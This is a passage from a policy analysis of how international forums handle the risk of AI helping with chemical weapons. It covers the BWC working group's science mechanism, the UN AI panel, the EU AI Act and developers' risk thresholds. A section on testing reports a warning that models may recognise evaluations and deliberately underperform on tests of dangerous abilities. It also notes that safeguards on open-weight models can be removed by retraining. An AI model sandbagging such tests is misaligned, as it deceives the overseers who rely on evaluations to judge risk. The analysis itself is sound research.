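The group's limited membership helps it agree on lists but causes resentment among non-members. The decades-old dispute over export controls came up again at the Biological Weapons Convention talks in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes how some importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves. Controls on AI chemistry tools would probably revive the argument in The Hague.

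REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. Governments, companies and researchers have met in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. The 2024 Seoul summit produced a *Blueprint for Action*, which calls for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction by states or non-state actors, including terrorists. This wording covers chemical weapons and is more direct than the titles of the General Assembly's resolutions.

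About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. A summit can publish a text like this because states that dislike it can stay out. Being voluntary also makes the Blueprint weak, since it has no staff to carry it out and no procedure for checking whether states follow it. Most of it concerns armed forces, so its sentence on weapons of mass destruction gives governments little guidance on what to ask of a company that sells chemistry software.

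### The Biological Weapons Convention talks

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of these forums to creating a science advice system like the OPCW's. The treaty bans biological weapons and toxins (the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers toxins), but no organisation verifies compliance. Its Implementation Support Unit has four full-time posts, one funded only until 2027.

In 2022, the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen it. The group's seven topics include verification, science and technology, and help for developing countries. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil chairs the group, which must adopt its final report by consensus and submit it to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

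The group met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. In his opening remarks, Meyer cited recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said this created new security challenges as well as opportunities for medicine, and that a gap could open between what the technology can do and what governments can do to prevent its misuse. He said the group's work mattered because of the need to close that gap.

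The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) is in the Chair's own words, which the states had not agreed to. It does not mention AI by name, but encourages governments to voluntarily share their views on "emerging and converging technologies". This broad wording will not date as quickly, but it does not commit anyone to look at AI in particular.

The group has moved steadily towards a finished text. Delegates had formally agreed on around half of it in December 2025, according to CBW Events. Meyer told delegates that the share was 70 per cent in February 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and it was 90.6 per cent on 18 August. The support unit put the share at 93.5 per cent by the end of the August session, but that count included passages that delegates had accepted only in informal meetings, so it is not comparable with the 18 August figure.

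The percentages make the talks look closer to success than they are, because every agreement is provisional until the whole report passes and the remaining passages include the hardest ones. Meyer set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties and the question of economic sanctions so that delegates could make progress on the rest.

The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* shows how one delegation can slow agreement on a report over issues other than the science itself. Russia declined to confirm several passages about science advice unless others confirmed a paragraph in a different part of the report. Only the United States rejected wording on geographical representation and gender balance among the experts, though others called it standard UN language.

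### The proposed science mechanism

The working group wants to set up a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. In the October 2025 draft, it has two permanent parts: a Review Group, to which every State Party may send one expert, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 members. The Review Group would review a subject first, and the Reporting Committee would then prepare findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions. None of these bodies could make policy.

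The design is a compromise between governments that want every country represented and those that want a small expert body. The International Science Council (2025), which represents scientific organisations, had recommended a dedicated body to assess new technologies systematically. At UNIDIR's August event, participants looked to the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board as one model. It also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms. Speakers with experience of advisory bodies said recording disagreements in a report could be more useful than hiding them.

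Governments would have more control over the new mechanism than they have over the OPCW's Board, whose AI working group needed no vote. Under the October 2025 draft, a similar group on biological risks could be formed only if there was enough money and no State Party objected. The review conference would also choose the broad themes by consensus, so a state that did not want experts to examine AI could try to keep it off the list.

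The argument over reporting was partly about the same question of control. On 18 August, delegates discussed a paragraph under which the Reporting Committee would write an annual report "for consideration by the Review Conference", which normally meets every five years. The Chair asked whether he could remove the brackets around the phrase, and nobody objected. South Korea, France and Panama then explained that they had thought he was deleting the phrase, when he was making it part of the agreed text.

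The United Kingdom objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Germany, Singapore, Panama and others also wanted states to receive reports every year, and the United States proposed sending them to the annual Meeting of States Parties. Russia replied that Article XII of the treaty assigns the review of scientific progress to the review conference. Cuba opposed sending reports to the annual meeting, and Iran wanted the committee's work to go through the Review Group first. Niger suggested combining annual reports with a consolidated one before each review conference.

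The next day, a smaller group under a Pakistani facilitator found a solution close to Niger's idea. The Review Group would report to the States Parties every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years. The wording does not say that the annual meeting would consider the reports, a step Russia and Iran had resisted. Annual reports are useful for a subject such as AI, because a mechanism created in 2027 might otherwise have had no formal audience for its findings until 2032. But governments might still have no agreed occasion to act on a warning in those reports.

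Delegates also disagreed about how to protect the experts' independence. Canada and Australia wanted members to declare conflicts of interest, as scientists routinely do. Russia feared that others would use unfounded accusations to block experts. India suggested voluntary declarations and mentioned concerns about politicisation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. This matters for AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

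The October 2025 draft does not mention the OPCW or its Scientific Advisory Board, but it would let the chair of a temporary working group invite experts from "other relevant organizations". Observers could also attend meetings with the Chair's written approval and submit their views in writing. A member of the OPCW's Board could help with a study of AI, but only by invitation. The draft does not provide for joint meetings, a standing seat or a duty to exchange reports.

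This looks more like an omission than a deliberate barrier. The same draft requires the support unit to consult other international organisations before states approve assistance projects, to avoid duplication. It has no equivalent rule for scientific studies, although it encourages states in general terms to involve relevant organisations. An earlier programme of expert meetings was more specific. A United Nations document (2019) lists the OPCW among the bodies whose work those meetings should take into account. An agenda published by the OPCW shows that its Board once had an item on strengthening science advice for the biological weapons treaty.

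The delegates have revised the draft several times since October 2025. CBW Events' account of the August 2026 session mentions no proposal to add a link with the OPCW. Contact with the OPCW could also be closer in practice. The draft report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) lists UNIDIR, UNICRI, the IAEA and the World Health Organization among those attending that December, but the OPCW does not appear in its list of international organisations.

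The mechanism would also need money and staff. CBW Events reports that in February 2026 delegates agreed to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from States Parties' regular contributions, and to allow temporary working groups to be funded by a mix of regular and voluntary contributions. Regular funding would make the committee less dependent on a few interested donors than the OPCW's AI working group was. The October 2025 draft would have expanded the support unit to seven people, but in February delegates left the number open. Even seven would be very few to handle two new mechanisms and the unit's existing work.

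The working group's tenth session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, and its mandate expires at the end of the year. The Meeting of States Parties should then set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put some decisions into effect immediately. If it did, the science mechanism could probably produce its first annual report in 2028, in time for the OPCW's own review conference.

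The talks could still fail. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one the process "risks imploding". CBW Events reports that some individual delegates were already wondering whether to use another forum. One possibility would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. Science advice under the Protocol could in principle cover both, but the Protocol has no permanent staff or regular meetings, so governments would have to create the necessary institutions.

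## How general AI governance bodies handle chemical risk

Governments set up AI bodies to deal with the technology as a whole rather than any one weapon, so these bodies have to consider jobs, elections, children and cyberattacks as well as chemical weapons. Several now recognise chemical misuse as a risk, but they usually treat it together with biological weapons and rely heavily on what AI companies tell them.

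| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | Chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Yearly reports and shorter briefs | Part of a gap in the evidence; military side excluded |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discussions between governments | Non-military questions only |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | A scientific assessment | Covered together with biological weapons |
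| International network of AI institutes | National institutes and the European Union | Work on how to test AI models | Some members test for it |
| European Union | 27 member states | Binding rules and a voluntary code | A named risk for makers of the most capable models |
| G7 and OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | Voluntary principles, a code and company reports | Named in the G7 code |
| US-China AI dialogue | Two governments | Talks and a channel for incidents | Unclear |

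### The UN's Scientific Panel

The Panel grew out of the advisory body on AI that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, he did so partly because 118 countries had taken no part in any influential international process on AI. In September 2024, the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue within the UN. Member states accepted both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the General Assembly approved the terms of reference in August 2025.

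The Assembly appointed 40 experts in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from all five UN regional groups and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Assembly looked for expertise in AI and related fields, such as safety, policy and ethics. It did not ask for chemists or toxicologists, whereas the OPCW's AI working group included several chemists.

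The Panel assesses existing research and is not allowed to prescribe policy. It first met in March 2026 and finished its first report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has little on chemical weapons. Its list of evidence gaps includes an entry on the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies by non-state actors, but nothing below the heading concerns toxic chemicals. The Panel wrote that AI was progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. It then discussed deliberately created pandemics.

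AI's benefits to chemistry get more attention than its chemical risks. The Panel described self-driving laboratories that collected more than ten times as much data in the search for new materials. The UN report does not mention that the OPCW's working group wanted formal monitoring of such laboratories.

Resolution 79/325 also limits the Panel to the non-military domain, and the Panel concluded that chemical and biological misuse fell outside its mandate to the extent that it concerned military matters. The Panel can therefore study how a terrorist might use AI to plan a chemical attack, but not how an army might.

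The division between civilian and military AI is hard to apply to chemistry. An AI model that helps design a toxic compound works the same way for civilian and military users, and evidence about its abilities is relevant to both. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both, because it requires states to prohibit anyone under their jurisdiction from doing what the states themselves are banned from doing. Limiting the panel to civilian AI still has a practical purpose, because governments that disagree about military AI might not have agreed to a panel that could investigate their armed forces.

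### A search for the OPCW in the Panel's report

Searching an AI body's main document for "OPCW" and "Chemical Weapons Convention" is one simple way to check whether the body has connected its work to the chemical weapons ban. The United Nations report contains neither term in its text or its 386 references, though the OPCW had published its own study of AI four months earlier.

The Panel listed the AI summits, three conferences, two standards bodies, the OECD's partnership on AI, the network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum as places where developers, governments and scientists could talk. The list includes no disarmament body. The Panel called the listed venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and described a UN platform as one promising option for a continuous discussion open to every country.

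The Panel's support staff came from a similar group of organisations. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinated the secretariat, and nine rapporteurs came from five parts of the UN system that deal with industrial development, telecommunications, human rights, peacekeeping, and education and science. None came from the Office for Disarmament Affairs or the OPCW, though the OPCW's absence is less surprising because it is independent of the UN.

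This test is limited because an organisation can influence a report without being named in it, and being named is weak evidence of cooperation. The report was also preliminary and had to cover subjects from farming to mental health in three months. The missing terms show that the Panel did not direct readers to the chemical weapons regime, but its members may still have known about the OPCW or been in contact with its staff.

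The Panel can correct the omission without a new resolution, because it may issue thematic briefs between its annual reports. Its first suggested topics included the environment, child safety, the law, financial markets and space, but not chemical or biological misuse. It also said it was ready to take on tasks from member states. Governments that belong to both the UN and the OPCW could ask for a brief on what is known about AI and non-state chemical threats. The Panel would need outside chemists, and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board would be an obvious source.

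### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the Panel's findings. Every UN member could take part in the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which makes the Dialogue far more inclusive than most AI meetings. The session opened a week of digital events that also included the AI for Good summit (IISD, 2026). The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

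According to the United Nations (2026), the Dialogue's secretariat combines the Secretary-General's office, the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO. These organisations have extensive expertise in networks, education and digital policy, but none has a mandate on chemical weapons.

The Dialogue is also limited to non-military matters, though a delegation could still raise terrorist misuse, laboratory access or safeguards on chemistry software. Doing so could reach officials responsible for AI, many of whom do not attend OPCW meetings in The Hague. But the Dialogue cannot bind governments or companies, and it meets for only two days a year, which leaves little time for any single risk.

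### The International AI Safety Report

A separate scientific assessment began with the first AI safety summit, which the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in 2023. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an analysis by a British research institute, more than 100 independent experts wrote the assessment's 3 February 2026 edition, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references. More than 30 countries, the European Union and the OECD nominated people to advise the experts.

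The report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. It treats chemical and biological weapons as one subject. Its experts noted that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. They also found it difficult to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still hindered people from making them. The OPCW's working group, which approached the subject from chemistry, reached a similar position a month later.

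Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and the UN report cites the safety report repeatedly. This overlap saves work and makes contradictions between the two reports less likely, but it also means that their agreement on a finding is not independent confirmation. If the safety report's experts say more about pathogens than about toxic chemicals, the UN report is likely to do the same.

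The summit that started the process already paid more attention to biology than to chemistry. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes its declaration, in which governments singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern. There is good reason to put pathogens first, because a disease can spread from person to person, so a single release could do more damage than a toxic chemical, which harms only those exposed to it. However, the two kinds of weapon need different materials and skills, so conclusions about one do not necessarily hold for the other.

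### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models directly. Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes their work of comparing methods for testing models more precisely.

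The network has no power over companies, and the national institutes do the testing. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has specialists in chemical and biological misuse. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is instructed to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Both test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

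These institutes probably know more than any other public body about what current models can do with dangerous chemistry. They cannot publish much of it, because a detailed account of which questions a model answered well would help people looking for a model to misuse. Their governments all belong to the OPCW, but a finding in London or Washington reaches the Technical Secretariat only if someone decides to send it.

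Most countries have no such institute. The United Nations report notes that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and it suggests national and regional institutes as one way to build that capacity. Until these institutes exist, officials applying the Convention in smaller countries will have to rely on tests by foreign governments or by the companies themselves.

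### The European Union's rules

The European Union has gone furthest in legally requiring AI developers to address chemical risk. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread on a large scale. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold only the largest models reach. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

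The Act's preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers should consider, including the ways AI could lower the barriers to making weapons. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. It lists four risks that developers must always assess: these weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Under the code, a developer describes how someone could cause the harm, decides in advance what level of risk it would accept, and tests the model against that level. It then adds safeguards if necessary and reports the result to the AI Office. The developer still chooses the acceptable level but must justify the choice to a regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show compliance in another way. The duties took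 effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not cover many of the tools that concerned the OPCW's working group, which are specialised programs for planning chemical synthesis. A small company can build such a program with a tiny fraction of the computing power in the Act's threshold. The Act also excludes AI systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it has little bearing on a government's weapons programme.

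The United Nations report argues that specialised tools are easier to govern in high-stakes fields, citing medical AI, which fits into existing rules on diagnosis. Regulators already approve medical products before doctors use them, but chemistry software has no equivalent regulator. It would gain the same advantage only if someone created one or export control authorities decided to oversee it.

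### The G7, the OECD and the US-China dialogue

In 2023, the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should identify and reduce risks before release. It specifically mentions the possibility that AI could make chemical weapons easier for non-state actors to develop. The code is clearer on this risk than most intergovernmental texts on AI, but it is voluntary.

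The OECD, whose members are mainly wealthy democracies, runs the reporting system for the code. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. It also keeps a database of AI incidents, which the United Nations report compares to safety practices in mature industries. Either the published answers or the database could help show how companies handle chemical misuse, although a public database is the wrong place for the details of a serious case. The OECD has long coordinated chemical testing methods, but for safety rather than security.

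Political attention shifted to company leaders in 2026. Executives of the leading AI companies joined the heads of government at the G7 summit in Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That summit and the UN's Global Dialogue took place within about six weeks of each other.

An arrangement between the United States and China could matter more than either, because so much of the AI industry is in those two countries. The United Nations report counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. The two countries also had about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.

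In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios described the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement referred to an AI dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

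It is unclear whether either government would use the channel to report suspected chemical misuse. The channel could be valuable in an emergency, for example if someone in one country appeared to be using a model from the other to prepare an attack. Both countries are parties to the Convention, so they already have a lawful reason to cooperate on such a case. But the OPCW and other states would not learn of it unless one of the two governments told them. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does not see the bilateral talks as a substitute for a wider body.

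### How developers set their own thresholds

All these bodies need to know whether a model can substantially help someone make a chemical weapon, and the first answer usually comes from the model's developer. Large AI companies define levels of dangerous ability in advance and promise to add safeguards if a model reaches them. They report test results in a system card, which is published with a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards.

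OpenAI groups biological and chemical capabilities into one category in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

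Anthropic also groups chemical and biological weapons together. Its 2025 policy set a threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. By 2026 it had a higher threshold, CB-2, for novel chemical or biological weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

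Those two statements can both be true, since a model may speed up an expert team's work without enabling it to create something new. But the decision depends on how the company interprets words such as "significantly" and "novel", and the company also sells the model. Other experts could look at the same tests and disagree. According to the United Nations report, developers' thresholds lack standardised evaluation and external verification, and government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share.

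Self-assessment has advantages. Developers know their models best and can act before a regulator has heard of a problem. They have also applied their thresholds cautiously. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both turned on stronger protections for new models because they could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. However, OpenAI explained its decision mainly in terms of biological harm, which shows that a combined rating for biological and chemical risk may reveal little about chemistry.

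Another difficulty is that OpenAI's framework concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This makes sense for a company deciding which risks need its strictest controls, but the Convention has no minimum number of victims. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed just over a dozen people, and an attack of that size would be a grave matter for the OPCW even if AI help with it fell below a company's threshold. A model under the threshold could therefore still be useful to a chemical attacker.

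### Problems with the tests

The evidence for threshold decisions is also becoming harder to interpret. Developers commonly test models by asking them difficult technical questions, having specialists try to extract dangerous help, and comparing what people can do with and without the model. The United Nations report describes several general weaknesses in AI testing that apply to these methods.

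Testers keep their questions private because a high score exaggerates a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training. In chemistry, the questions and answers may also be hazardous in themselves. But secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking whether the questions measured anything important.

Tests that understate a model's dangerous abilities are more worrying than tests that overstate them. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the Panel warned that they could deliberately perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities, with or without instructions from a person. Standard tests are also better suited to models that answer questions than to agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with software tools. A test of an agent connected to an automated laboratory would need to cover the whole system, including the equipment and the human supervisors.

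The Panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A company could therefore test its protections against chemical misuse thoroughly in English and still miss weaknesses in other languages. The OPCW has a strong interest in this problem because it has members in every region.

Controls on misuse differ most between closed models, which run on the developer's computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests and block accounts, although the Panel judged even these controls insufficient. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do almost nothing to stop misuse, and users can remove the safeguards by retraining it. But open-weight models also let researchers in poorer countries adapt AI to local needs and keep sensitive data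 at home, and many OPCW members would resist restrictions that removed these benefits.

The Panel compared this situation with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is normal. Assessing AI models independently for chemical misuse would require examiners who understand both AI and toxic chemicals, secure facilities, and access to models that companies regard as trade secrets. The national institutes have some of these, but they depend on the companies' cooperation, and the OPCW has no part in the process.

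### Mapping the institutions

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted this arrangement, in which several institutions have different functions, instead of a single organisation. It was responding to proposals for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023 and Guterres had supported.

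Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, built a dataset of international AI institutions for *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* and followed their development from 2015 to 2024. He looked at their scale (how many there are), diversity (how much they differ), density (how closely they crowd or connect with one another) and hierarchy (whether some rank above others).

Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, found overlapping arrangements but no central regulator, as did Tallberg and colleagues. He attributes the rapid growth of these arrangements to AI's cross-border effects, which have led governments and private organisations to look for global answers. His data end in 2024, before the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue. Those two have a wider membership than most of their predecessors, but neither has authority over the other arrangements.

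Natorski explains why governments keep creating new forums for AI governance. He studied public documents and attended UN and other meetings until mid-2025, and found that governments described AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as both an opportunity and a threat. If AI is unprecedented, older solutions seem inadequate and a new forum seems the natural response. Governments also put AI on the agendas of existing organisations, including the OPCW.

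His argument may help explain why the Panel overlooked the OPCW. People who think of AI as a new problem will look first for other AI institutions, and the chemical weapons ban is older than almost all of them. Natorski also found that governments still make the final decisions in these forums, even where companies and civil society take part. The same governments sit in the OPCW, the UN and most of the AI bodies, so they could instruct their delegations to connect these bodies' work.

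## What fragmentation costs and what separate forums contribute

Handling AI and chemical weapons risks in many separate forums can cause four problems. Forums may repeat one another's work, and some questions may belong to no forum. Small delegations may be unable to keep up with the meetings. Governments may also go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to whichever body suits them best. Each problem needs its own evidence. A long list of forums, for example, shows that duplication is possible but not that it is happening.

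### Repeated work

Two forums duplicate work if they gather the same evidence to answer the same question and neither uses the other's results. Similar descriptions of their work don't show that this is happening. The United Nations Panel's report has a title that refers to AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and the OPCW also asked its AI working group to identify risks and opportunities, but the Panel had to consider the whole of society, while the OPCW's group considered one treaty.

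The group's terms of reference contained nine general questions as well as the six technical areas. The table compares seven of these questions with the closest work elsewhere.

| Question for the OPCW's group | Closest work elsewhere | Is it the same question? |
|---|---|---|
| What can people do with AI in chemistry that they could not do before? | International AI Safety Report; tests by national AI institutes | Largely, although the others combine chemistry with biology |
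| Which existing safeguards could help to prevent misuse? | UN Panel; European Union and G7 codes | Partly; the OPCW needs those that fit the Convention |
| Which AI tools are ready for the OPCW to use? | The IAEA's work on its own office systems | Partly; the tasks are similar but the data differ |
| What red flags could reveal misuse of an AI system? | "Red-flag" tests of AI models | No; one concerns people's behaviour and the other a model's abilities |
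| How might AI affect verification? | Verification talks under the Biological Weapons Convention | No; that treaty has no inspections for AI to improve |
| How will AI change the chemical industry? | UN Panel's work on AI and the economy | No; the OPCW needs to know what happens inside chemical plants |
| How can the OPCW promote responsible use of AI? | REAIM summits on responsible military AI | No; one concerns chemistry and the other armed forces |

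Only the first question involved anything close to duplication. The safety report's experts and the OPCW's group both reviewed research on how far AI reduces the skill that chemical work requires, so some of their effort probably overlapped. However, agreement between specialists from two fields is useful when the evidence is uncertain.

A gap can also go unnoticed when groups use the same term differently. The OPCW wanted red flags that would help officials notice someone misusing an AI tool. Pannu and colleagues, whose research the OPCW's group cited, use "red flags" for tests that show whether a model has dangerous abilities. Someone who confused the two might conclude that another forum had already done the OPCW's work.

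The group also reused other people's research where it could. It took its count of cloud laboratories from RAND and drew on a SIPRI paper about export controls, so it did not have to survey either subject itself.

Duplication could become a bigger problem if bodies under several treaties start to monitor AI permanently. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, held an online meeting in November 2023 on what AI could mean for the Biological Weapons Convention. In February 2024 it brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to try out a science advisory body for that treaty, with AI as the test topic. The experts wanted a continuous review of AI trends (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024). The OPCW's group made much the same recommendation for chemistry two years later.

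If both treaties follow this advice, their experts will need the same general information about what new models can do, how much they cost and who can use them. Only their analysis of the consequences for chemistry or biology would differ. Gathering the general information once for both treaties is probably the easiest saving available.

### Toxins under two treaties

A specific task that no forum can carry out would be evidence of a gap. Two treaties can leave such a gap even when both cover the same substance.

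Ricin, a poison found in castor beans, falls under both the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers it as a toxic chemical and lists it in Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. The Biological Weapons Convention bans it as a weapon because it is also a toxin, meaning a poison that a living organism produces. That ban covers toxins made by any method, so a laboratory could not avoid it by synthesizing ricin instead of extracting it from plants.

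The OPCW has the clearest responsibility for routine checks on ricin. States Parties may keep it only for a few purposes, such as medical research, and must declare facilities that make more than very small amounts. OPCW inspectors can visit these facilities. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a government that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. If the suspect is an individual, the national police investigate. After an alleged attack, either the OPCW or a team sent by the UN Secretary-General could investigate, and the two would need to agree on their roles.

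Responsibility is less clear for most other toxins. Ricin and saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, are the only toxins in the Convention's schedules. Botulinum toxin is not listed. Both treaties ban it as a weapon, but neither provides routine international checks on who makes it. The same would be true of a new toxin designed with AI.

AI makes the division harder to maintain. Experts usually treat software that designs proteins as a biology tool, so the science mechanism proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention would be a natural place to study it. But a toxic protein harms people as a poison does, without spreading from person to person like a virus, and the OPCW has more experience with poisons. The OPCW's earlier working group on biotoxins devoted its mandate to how laboratories should analyse them. The OPCW could concentrate on detection and analysis while the biological forum followed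 the design tools, but governments have not agreed to divide the work this way.

Some uncertainty would remain even if one organisation handled both treaties, because the States Parties would still have to agree among themselves on what to declare. According to the OPCW, its Director of Verification, Carolyn Browne, told the AI working group in April 2025 that States Parties disagree about which chemicals and facilities they should declare. One of her examples was biomediated production, which uses living organisms or their components to make chemicals. Two countries with identical plants could therefore submit different declarations.

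### Responsibility for remote laboratories

Suppose a customer in one country uses AI software from a second country to plan an experiment, then sends the instructions to a cloud laboratory in a third. The Convention's ban applies to everyone involved if all three countries are parties. Each country must outlaw prohibited work on its territory, and the customer's government must also criminalize such work by its nationals abroad.

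Responsibility for checking customers and experiments is much less clear. The laboratory's owner decides who can open an account. Export control officials may have a role because, as the SIPRI paper explained, cloud laboratories can transfer both materials and technical knowledge across borders. OPCW inspectors visit declared facilities, but Browne warned that new methods could allow production in quantities too small to require a state declaration. The national AI institutes test models and do not normally oversee laboratories.

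No international forum has taken responsibility for deciding which customers a cloud laboratory should accept, what records it should keep or which experiments it should refuse. The OPCW's group discussed possible measures, including identity checks and software that screens requests for dangerous chemicals. It then recommended monitoring the laboratories, which would help the OPCW understand the problem but would not set rules for the laboratories.

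The gap looks manageable. A review of self-driving laboratories by Tobias and Wahab, which the group cited, also considered their safety and security risks manageable if people remain clearly accountable and cybersecurity is strong. The OPCW is the most suitable body to develop guidance on the chemistry. But many cloud laboratories also serve biologists, so it would make sense to involve specialists from the Biological Weapons Convention so that companies don't face two sets of customer checks.

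Until then, responsibility falls mainly on national governments, many of which are poorly prepared. Browne said almost a third of States Parties had not yet passed laws to enforce their obligations under the Convention. That is roughly 60 countries. A remote laboratory in one of them could be subject to the treaty's ban without any national official having clear powers to investigate it.

The testing of AI models may have another gap. The newsletter osint4cbrne, in *Mind the Chemical Gap*, claims that safety tests measure biological risks in detail but mostly overlook chemical ones, and that none test whether models can help detect chemical weapons. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and institutes keep many of their tests secret. The AI institutes could help settle this by telling the OPCW which chemical subjects their tests cover, without revealing the questions.

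### The burden on small delegations

Attending many forums is a greater burden for governments that can send fewer people. The calendar below shows the schedule a small team would have if it covered five of the relevant meetings between August and December 2026. The dates of the biological meetings come from CBW Events and those of the OPCW Conference from TASS.

| Meeting | Dates | City | Scheduled working days |
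|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention working group, ninth session | 17–21 August | Geneva | 5 |
| Conference on autonomous weapons | Week before the OPCW Conference | Geneva | 5 |
| OPCW Conference of the States Parties | 23–27 November | The Hague | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention working group, tenth session | 7–11 December | Geneva | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention annual meeting | 14–16 December | Geneva | 3 |
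| Total | | Two cities | 23 |

These 23 days are about a fifth of the weekdays in the five months, but 18 of them fall within a stretch of 23 weekdays from mid-November to mid-December. A diplomat who attended everything would have only one free week in that period and would have to travel from Geneva to The Hague and back. The count also excludes preparation, the General Assembly's First Committee in New York and the OPCW Executive Council's October session.

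The calendar measures workload but does not prove duplication, because AI takes up only part of the meeting time. The autonomous weapons talks concern AI throughout but do not cover chemistry software. The August working group spent much of its time on sanctions, funding and verification. If all AI discussions moved to a single forum, a small delegation would still have to attend most of the 23 days.

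One delegate cannot always keep up with even a single meeting. On 19 August, five groups of delegates in Geneva discussed different parts of the draft report at the same time. Several delegations had only one person available most of the time, according to CBW Events, and some smaller ones said privately that they could not follow everything. Delegates also received five new versions of the draft between Monday night and Friday morning.

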